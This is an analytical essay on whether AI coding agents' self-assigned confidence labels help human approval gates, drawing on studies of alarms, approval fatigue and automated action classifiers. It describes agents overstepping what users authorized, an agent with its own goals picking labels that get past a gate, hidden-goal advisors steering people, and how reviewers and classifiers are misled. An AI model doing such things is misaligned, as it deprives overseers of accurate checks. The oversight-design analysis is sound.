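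A likelihood alarm indicates how probable a fault is. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people doing two tasks at once. The main task was tracking. In the second, people decided whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, while a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that automated monitoring can improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily increasing the demands on it.

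But researchers have also warned that graded alarms may make pilots less responsive. Suppose the 140 warnings above are split into 40 urgent ones, of which 30 are real, and 100 mild ones, of which 15 are real. An operator who learns to answer only the urgent warnings misses 15 errors that the alarm detected. That is worse than investigating all 140 warnings, but much better than ignoring them all because most are false. So the benefit of grading depends on what the operator would have done without it.

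How people respond to a label also depends on where the designer sets the threshold for using it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which deals with cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, distinguishes between how well an alert can tell dangerous events from harmless ones and the threshold at which it sounds, which determines the balance between missed events and false alerts. Similarly, an agent could call an action "confident" when its estimated chance of being right is above 70%, or only when it is above 95%. With the higher threshold, fewer errors would be labeled "confident", but the engineer would have more actions to read.

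Unlike an alarm, which is silent most of the time, a label appears on every action. If most commands are exploratory, as they were in the EPISTEME experiment, the label will hardly stand out as a warning.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

Showing people a model's confidence can help them rely on it more appropriately without improving their results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people recruited online predicted whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation. They then chose between their own prediction and a model's, earning 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one.

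Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people, and these figures were well calibrated. When the model's confidence was above 80%, these participants chose its prediction more often than people who couldn't see the figure. Below 60%, they seemed to choose it less often. People who didn't see the figure relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

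The effect appeared even when participants had to decide whether to leave the prediction to the model without seeing what it had predicted. This resembles approving an action based on its label without reading the command, although the study's labels rated predictions, not actions.

Yet the final predictions were no more accurate with the confidence figures than without them. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. When the model's confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too, so those who rejected its prediction had no better prediction to use instead. Zhang and colleagues also told some participants the marital status of the person in each case, which the model lacked, but this made no significant difference.

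An engineer may have more to contribute. If the agent doubts its edit because it can't tell which of two addresses the payment provider now uses, the engineer can look it up or ask a colleague. But if the agent doubts a difficult change to the database code and the engineer doesn't understand that code either, the engineer learns from the label only that the change might be wrong.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

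Calibrated labels can lead to worse decisions if the engineer follows them in the obvious way. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of each of 100 actions and 60% sure of each of another 100, and both figures are correct on average. The engineer also has a first impression of each action.

| The agent's confidence | The engineer's impression | Actions | Right actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Looks fine | 70 | 70 |
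| 80% | Looks wrong | 30 | 10 |
| 60% | Looks fine | 40 | 24 |
| 60% | Looks wrong | 60 | 36 |

This time, approving a right action gains 1 point and approving a wrong one loses 1, so the engineer should approve any group in which more than half the actions are right. The engineer should therefore stop only the 30 actions that look wrong but that the agent is 80% sure are right, which gives a score of 90.

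A more natural rule is to trust the agent when it is surer and otherwise rely on one's own impression. An engineer who does this approves all 100 of the 80% actions, but only the 40 of the 60% actions that look fine. This scores 68, compared with 80 for approving everything and 78 for ignoring the labels and approving whatever looks fine.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Among actions that look wrong to the engineer, the agent's higher confidence is a reason to trust it less. If the agent is sure of such an action, the engineer may have information the agent lacks, such as that the provider is about to close the address in the configuration file. If the agent has doubts too, both may just be reacting to an unfamiliar but harmless command.

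Few people would guess this rule, and better calibration wouldn't help, because both figures are already correct. The engineer could find the pattern in a log only if it included their own impressions, preferably written down before the label appeared.

### Words of certainty and doubt

People treat a model's wording as a sign of how sure it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read a model's explanation and judge how likely its answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). The probabilities the models assigned to their answers did better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey.

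The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up made people more confident in the answer. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, an engineer might find an agent's action more convincing because the agent gave a longer reason for it.

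To estimate the effect of truthful wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In these, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in the income experiment, people could better tell when the model might be wrong but were no better at finding the right answer.

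*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "With high degree of confidence it's" | 92% |

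The figures are all multiples of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings, and small differences mean little. But the gap between sure and unsure phrases is very large. If engineers read action labels this way, they would react far more strongly than is warranted in the 200-action example, where 80% of confident actions and 50% of exploratory ones were right. However, the experiment didn't show participants the word "exploratory", which doesn't sound like an admission of doubt.

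Expressions of doubt from an AI can improve people's answers even when they don't indicate which of the AI's answers are wrong. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a supposed AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For one of these groups, the researchers picked half of the answers at random and began them with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

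| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half beginning "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | — | 74.2% |

The uncertain phrases seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. People who saw them did about as well on the answers without such a phrase as on those with one. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less would have helped. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, random doubt would mostly lead engineers to stop good actions. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems" had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and neither was statistically significant.

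Expressions of doubt can help even when they are uninformative, so an experiment on action labels needs a group that sees randomly assigned labels. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a general increase in caution for evidence that the labels marked the right actions to check.

### The kind of doubt matters

An agent can be unsure in ways that are of no interest to the person checking its work. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with 30 programmers who used code suggested by an AI. They saw the suggestions in three forms:

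- plain code;
- code with highlights on the pieces that the model had given the lowest probability when writing them;
- code with highlights on the pieces that a separate model expected a programmer to change.

Highlighting the parts of the code likely to need changes led to faster work and more targeted edits. Highlighting improbable parts did not bring the same benefit. Programmers are more interested in which parts will need correcting, and an improbable part may be fine as it is. For example, a variable name can be improbable because many other names would have worked equally well, so checking it wastes time.

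This experiment is close to action labels because the highlights marked parts of the AI's work rather than a final answer. It suggests that a label should predict whether the engineer would want to change or stop the action. In the payment job, the agent might be unsure which of two equivalent commands to use to restart the service, but sure that the list of paid customers is complete. The choice of command doesn't matter to the engineer, but an incomplete list would make some customers pay twice.

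The programmers also wanted explanations for the highlights, to help them diagnose the bugs. But explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, though their confidence had increased. The AI's reported accuracy was 76%. Participants who were more confident in their initial answers were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI, and the odds fell by about 42% with each additional point of confidence.

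An engineer who already has a firm opinion may resist a label that contradicts it, whether or not the opinion is right. The agent's explanation for the label is most useful if it contains something the engineer can check. For example, the engineer can easily verify "The provider changed its address last week", but "I have carefully reviewed the configuration" only makes the agent sound more reliable.

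### Experts working with agents

These experiments mostly concern single answers from an AI. People who work with an agent for an hour have to follow a series of decisions, many of which the agent makes first. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring assessment while thinking aloud. People who handed more of the work to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts were more inclined to break the task into parts and check the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. Participants decided for themselves how much to delegate, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who chose to delegate more. Even so, faster work in an experiment on labels shouldn't count as an improvement unless the results are also checked.

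Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial of how agents influence experts. It starts from the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. The researchers asked 50 analysts who practice causal inference to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory program with the help of Claude Code and recommend either expanding the program or ending it.

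*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes analysts who faced four analytical decisions before making a final recommendation. They had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, which statistical method to use, which farms to include, and whether larger producers should count for more. Each decision had two defensible options. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the AI agent advising them would favor. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

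Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's paper on the trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, reports that analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect of the coin flip can also be expressed as the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favored it and how often they chose it when the agent favored the other one.

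| What the agent's preference affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | +72 |
| Switching sides after having already taken one | +53 |
| The final recommendation | +17, not statistically significant |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | +23, not statistically significant |

Even though the direct effect on the recommendation was small, an agent can steer the outcome through intermediate choices that each look reasonable. The agent's preferences in the analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. In the payment job, one such choice would be how to identify customers who have already paid, made long before the engineer sees the restart.

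When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, analysts who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

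In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The trial tested advice, not action labels, and its questions had no single right answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that researchers can define appropriate reliance only when there is a right answer, so the 86% is not a rate of overreliance. The analysts may also have had good reason to value the agent's help. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

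Other reasons not to apply the 86% to everyday work are that the researchers told the agent to take a side, used a single task with artificial data, and studied analysts who were new to farming. But agents also favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no such instructions.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with AI advisors. Some advisors had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer one by roughly five to eight times. Yet in the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants called these advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral advisor. The most relevant finding for action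 labels is that people didn't notice, or at least didn't report, how much the agent had influenced them. If engineers said they still checked confident actions carefully, that would therefore be poor evidence that they did, and asking them whether the labels are useful wouldn't be much better.

That experiment shows that people can be satisfied with advice that leaves them worse off. However, it involved deliberate manipulation, which an honest but overconfident label does not.

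### Freeing attention or switching it off

The evidence supports two predictions about labeling an action "confident". The label might help the engineer focus on doubtful actions, as graded alarms helped people divide their attention between two tasks. Or the engineer might stop looking for errors in confident actions, with no benefit elsewhere.

Even experts may pay less attention when a tool signals that something is safe. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Such software marks suspicious areas, so readers may assume that unmarked areas are safe, much as an engineer might assume that an agent's action is safe because it is labelled confident. Six readers is a very small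 sample, but because they were the most skilled, they had the most accuracy to lose by paying less attention.

Researchers could test which prediction is right by having engineers oversee recorded agent runs in a copy of the payment system. All the engineers would see the same actions, some of them wrong, and decide whether to approve or stop each one. The researchers would record how long the engineers spent on each action, which files they opened and what they decided.

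| Compared with no labels | If "confident" frees attention | If it switches attention off |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on confident actions | Falls | Falls |
| Time spent on exploratory actions | Rises | Stays the same |
| Wrong exploratory actions stopped | More | About the same |
| Wrong confident actions stopped | About the same | Fewer |

Both predictions are consistent with engineers spending less time on actions labeled confident, so faster approval alone would not show which is correct. The most important measurement is how often engineers stop a wrong action when it is labeled confident, compared with when the same action has no label.

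Both effects could also occur together. In the 200-action example, 30 of the wrong actions are confident and 25 are exploratory. If engineers without labels stop 60% of each kind, they stop 33 wrong actions. If labels raise the rate to 84% for exploratory actions but lower it to 40% for confident ones, the total is still 33. Each percentage point lost on confident actions requires a gain of 1.2 points on exploratory ones to keep the total the same. If a confident error does twice as much damage on average as an exploratory one, the gain has to be 2.4 points to prevent the same amount of damage.

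The experiment needs three groups of engineers. One would see no labels, one would see the agent's actual labels, and one would see the same number of each label assigned to actions at random. If engineers stop more errors with random labels than with none, the labels are making them more careful in general, as in the medical experiment. If they stop even more with the real labels, the information in the labels is also helping.

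Within each group, half of the engineers should also have a second task, such as answering messages from colleagues. Labels that free up attention are useful only when attention is scarce, and an engineer with nothing else to do could check every action anyway. The researchers could also have some engineers record their own judgment before they see the label, as participants in the income experiment did. If these engineers stop more of the wrong actions labeled confident, showing the label later would be an easy improvement.

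The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose each engineer reviews 67 actions, and 10 of the 50 labeled confident are wrong. If the share of these errors that engineers stop fell from 60% to 50%, each group would need about 384 independent judgments to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so the number needed might nearly double to around 730. At 10 errors per engineer, that is 73 engineers per group. Comparing busy engineers with those who have no second task would take more engineers.

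A single session would still not show whether engineers gradually pay less attention. With 10 errors in 50 confident actions, they would soon learn to stay alert. In real work, they might see hundreds of confident actions succeed before one fails. Some of the engineers should therefore use the labels for several weeks, with errors inserted only rarely into a test system. If they stop as many wrong restarts in the last week as in the first, the labels have probably not made them less attentive. If they stop fewer, while engineers without labels do as well as before, a more accurate label might make the problem worse, because they would have even less reason to keep checking.

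## Using labels to decide which actions need approval

A gate that holds every action wastes the engineer's time, and a gate that holds none prevents no harm. To find the actions worth holding, let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, r the chance that a reviewer would stop it, and c the cost of one review. An action that runs at once has an expected loss of pL. An action that someone reviews first costs c, plus an expected loss of (1 − r)pL from harm the reviewer misses. Review is worthwhile when pL is greater than c + (1 − r)pL, which simplifies to:

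r × p × L > c

(This leaves out the cost of good actions that a reviewer stops by mistake.)

Suppose L is $500 and a review takes $2 of an engineer's time. An engineer who catches 90% of harmful actions should review any action with more than a 0.44% chance of harm. For an engineer who catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to 2.9%, because each review prevents less harm for the same $2.

### What a label can change

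A label is evidence only about p, not about how large the loss would be, how closely the engineer is reading or how much a review costs. Even its evidence about p is indirect, because "confident" means the agent expects the action to be right, and many wrong actions do no harm.

In the 200-action example, 20% of the confident actions and 50% of the exploratory ones were wrong. If every error were harmful, an engineer who catches 90% of them should review exploratory actions when the loss from a harmful error is above $4.44, and confident ones when it is above $11.11. The label therefore affects the decision only for losses between these two figures, since neither kind of action is worth reviewing below that range and both are above it. If only one error in ten does harm, the range becomes $44 to $111, but the upper figure is still only 2.5 times the lower. Losses vary far more than this.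 A failed log read costs almost nothing, while charging customers twice may cost hundreds of dollars.

A gate that sends every exploratory action to a person would therefore hold many actions that don't need approval. In the EPISTEME experiment, the models declared 75% of their shell commands to be information gathering or hypothesis tests. At that rate, the gate would interrupt the engineer 750 times per 1,000 commands and cost $1,500, mostly for harmless reads. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A gate that held only irreversible calls would interrupt 8 times per 1,000. The first gate would interrupt nearly 100 times as often, though the two figures come from different agents and tasks, and Anthropic's model Claude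 judged which calls were irreversible.

Meanwhile, a deletion labeled confident would go ahead without review. Say the agent is 98% sure that a folder contains only leftovers, and deleting it would cost the company $500 if the agent is wrong. Even if the agent's estimate is exactly right, the 2% chance of harm is more than four times the careful engineer's threshold of 0.44%, so the deletion needs a review. The label could justify skipping the review only if fewer than 0.44% of confident deletions did harm. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would need a record of about 670 such deletions, none of them harmful.

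### Gates for the payment job

The table applies the review rule to the five actions of the payment job. The chances and losses are invented, except for the restart's 14%, which follows from the earlier estimate that its three preconditions all hold 86% of the time. The last two columns give the net gain from reviewing each action, r × p × L − c, for an engineer who catches 90% of harmful actions and one who catches 13.6%.

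| Action | Label | Chance of harm | Loss | Gain, careful engineer | Gain, inattentive engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | Exploratory | 0.1% | $1 | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Queries the database | Exploratory | 1% | $20 | −$1.82 | −$1.97 |
| Installs a package | Exploratory | 5% | $100 | +$2.50 | −$1.32 |
| Edits a configuration file | Confident | 5% | $10 | −$1.55 | −$1.93 |
| Restarts the service | Confident | 14% | $500 | +$61.00 | +$7.52 |

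Adding up the gains for the actions that each gate holds gives the value of the gate.

| What the gate holds | Careful engineer | Inattentive engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | +$58.13 | +$0.30 |
| Exploratory actions | −$1.32 | −$5.29 |
| Confident actions | +$59.45 | +$5.59 |
| Actions that are hard to undo (the restart) | +$61.00 | +$7.52 |
| Actions that are hard to undo, and exploratory ones that change something (the restart and the installation) | +$63.50 | +$6.20 |

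Holding the exploratory actions is worse than having no gate. Holding the confident ones works well here, but only because the agent happened to label the restart confident. If it restarted the service "to see whether the job still crashes" and truthfully labeled that exploratory, the gate on confident actions would hold only the edit and lose $1.55. The gate based on reversibility holds the restart under either label, as long as the harness can detect that restarting this service charges real cards.

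The combined gate does best when the engineer is careful. The label flags the installation, a change the agent isn't sure about, and lets the edit run. When the engineer is inattentive, however, the extra review does more harm than good.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by their consequences. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The installation might fit the middle tier, where the engineer would be notified without getting another approval prompt.

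### When reviewers stop reading

People who see many approval prompts tend to approve them without looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

If at least 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve about as many, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Users who reject a plan may only be asking for a different approach, but the 39% still shows that users often push back when they have a substantial decision to make.

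A controlled study by Anthropic provides better evidence of fatigue. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of them. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands the check missed, the testers stopped 6, so having a person review what the check allowed would have caught about 5% of its misses.

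Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of this drop, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. If fatigue is a cause, each unnecessary prompt makes later reviews less useful. The restart in the payment job has an expected loss of $70, so a review prevents $11.90 of it at a 17% catch rate and $3.50 at 5%. If fatigue causes the whole drop, fifty earlier prompts about harmless reads would cost $8.40 in lost protection, on top of $100 in review time.

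A company ran this study on its own product and published it while making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. An engineer watching a real payment system would probably catch more than 13.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

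Developers' own accounts also suggest that approvals are often careless. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully review most or all generated code. It was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43% among those who hadn't. The sample was not representative, but the results suggest that warning engineers about risks won't be enough to keep the catch rate up.

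People can also switch the gate off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script, and labeling it "exploratory" wouldn't reveal what that code does. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would help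 the engineer judge L.

A harness can also reduce approval prompts without labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

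An automated check also changes the review rule because each review is so cheap. If a check costs one cent and catches 89% of harmful actions, it is worth running on any action with a potential loss of $500 and a chance of harm above about 0.002%. In practice, nearly every action with that potential loss exceeds this threshold, so labels aren't needed to decide which ones to check.

### A check that ignores the agent's explanations

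Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automated check worked in March 2026. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, ran without it. Edits inside the project folder also skipped it, because users can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went to a second model called the classifier.

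The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages, its descriptions of the tool calls or the tools' results. Removing the tools' results protected the classifier from hostile instructions in web pages and files. Anthropic removed the agent's text so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had approved an action or that the agent owned the file it was deleting. An action label is also a claim by the agent, so Anthropic would have the same reason to remove it.

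When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the decision. Given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

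Anthropic's comparison provides the strongest practical argument against letting actions skip approval because of their label, though it did not test labels directly. It restored the agent's messages and the tool results together, so it doesn't show how much harm the messages did by themselves. The messages were also free text, which can persuade in ways that a one-word label cannot.

Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and an agent pursuing goals of its own. A gate that lets "confident" actions run without approval is likely to let dangerous actions through in all four cases. An overeager or mistaken agent would often sincerely call its action confident. Planted instructions could specify the label along with the command, and an agent with its own goals would choose whichever label got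 the action through.

The classifier applied a quick filter, then checked whatever the filter had flagged more carefully. With both stages, it blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but blocked 8.5% of benign ones. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually only has to try again, because it learns the reason and can look for another way.

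In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Knowing how certain the agent was about its command wouldn't have helped the classifier determine what the user had allowed.

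Giving the classifier more facts did help later. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones that the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The harness can look up such facts about the environment without relying on the agent's account.

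Unlike some companies, OpenAI shows its automated reviewer some of the agent's text. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer typically sees the updates that the agent has shown the user, along with tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. In a test by Trębacz and colleagues, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but the figures don't show which design is better because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands.

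According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Those changes would include the restart in the payment job.

### Agents that ask when unsure

A gate that ignores everything the agent says also loses useful information. Suppose the agent finds two addresses for the payment provider and picks one. The edit looks the same whether the agent knew the right address or guessed, so neither the engineer nor the classifier can tell from the command that the agent was unsure. If the agent reported its doubt, that could prompt a review that nothing else would have triggered.

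Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, added a statistical guarantee to this idea. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives a probability to each option. KnowNo decides which options to keep by a method called conformal prediction:

1. The researchers collect N scenarios in which they know the right step, and record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that step.
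2. They choose a failure rate ε that they are willing to accept, and sort the recorded scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, that is the 341st score.
3. In a new situation, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

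If q is 0.8, for example, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave would ask which one if it gave the plastic bowl a probability of 55% and the metal bowl 35%. If the probabilities were 90% and 5%, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

The remaining options then include the right step at least 85% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cutoff comes from the model's record. This guarantee holds only if new situations are statistically similar to the recorded ones. For the robot to complete the task, the person must also choose correctly and the robot must be able to carry out the step.

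KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. It still requested help in 92% of trials when a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. One of the other methods had the model answer "Certain" or "Uncertain". This is close to labeling each action with one of two words, although the answer rated the choice of step, not the step's purpose. That method worked well at some success rates, but users couldn't set the error rate they wanted.

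The guarantee counts all failures equally, which is its main weakness for an approval gate. An agent could meet an 85% target even if every failure was a restart that charged customers twice.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, ask a more useful question than whether the agent is unsure, namely whether help would improve the result. They define the value of support as the probability that it would make the output materially better. They prove that the best policy is to seek help when this probability exceeds a threshold. If help means having an engineer correct a mistake, the value of support is roughly p × r, the chance of a mistake times the chance that the engineer fixes it. Their policy is therefore the review rule with the same L and c for every action. (They leave costs that vary between cases to future work.)

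Nobody knows the value of support in advance, so their algorithm estimates it with a score. It always seeks help when the score reaches a threshold, and occasionally does so below the threshold to detect cases where help would be useful. It then adjusts the threshold to keep the missed-support error close to a chosen target. This error is the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. The guarantee on the error holds however the cases arise, but it can be very loose. If the algorithm seeks help in 10% of the cases below the threshold, the largest term in the bound allows the error to exceed the target by 59 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would have been useful. After 100,000 such cases, this falls to about 6 points. In the experiments, the error settled near the target much sooner.

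Kiyani and colleagues tested three older, mostly small models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household plans and mathematics. They compared the algorithm with letting each model decide when to ask, at the same missed-support error. When the algorithm used a score learned from the wording of the task, it made fewer requests in all 12 combinations of model and task. When it used the model's stated confidence, it sometimes made fewer requests than the model did on its own and sometimes many more. The experiments didn't test action labels, but they suggest that an agent's past record on similar tasks is a better guide to when it needs help than its stated confidence.

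Agents already stop to ask users questions in everyday use. In a study of usage from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. When Claude Code stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice of approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. Claude itself classified these stops, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

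A question can also be more useful than a label. An engineer can answer "Which of these two addresses is current?" in seconds, but if the agent only labels the edit "exploratory", the engineer has to work out what the agent is unsure about. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing code that is critical, in live use or important for security, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were unclear.

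### Labels that add review and labels that remove it

An agent's request for help can add review but never remove it. A one-way label would work the same way. Labeling an action "exploratory" would make the gate hold it for approval even if it would otherwise have run, but labeling it "confident" would never release an action that the gate holds for another reason. With a two-way label, "confident" could also release a held action.

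A false label costs much less under a one-way gate. If the agent wrongly expresses doubt about the configuration edit, the careful engineer spends $2 on an unnecessary review. If a two-way gate releases the restart because the agent wrongly calls it confident, the company misses a review worth $61. If the agent calls every action confident, a one-way gate holds the same actions it would have held without labels.

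However, the engineer may review the restart less carefully if the prompt says "confident". To avoid this, the harness could show the label only when it expresses doubt.

A one-way label can't reduce the number of prompts, and it may add so many that the engineer stops reading them. It should therefore apply only to actions that change something, not to reads. Even then, it isn't worth using if the engineer is inattentive, as the combined gate in the payment job showed.

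The appeal of two-way labels is that they reduce approval prompts. For actions that can cause only small losses, they may be safe but are mostly unnecessary. If an edit can lose only $10, the careful engineer should review it only when the chance of harm is above 22%, and most edits could run without any label. A two-way label also creates an incentive during training for the agent to use whichever word lets it skip approval.

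Coding tools already use both kinds of rule for their agents' risk ratings. In OpenHands, the agent's rating is a two-way label by default, as is the flag in Cline when users let unflagged commands run. When OpenHands also applies its fixed rules, the label works one way, because the agent's "low" can't cancel a "high" from a rule.

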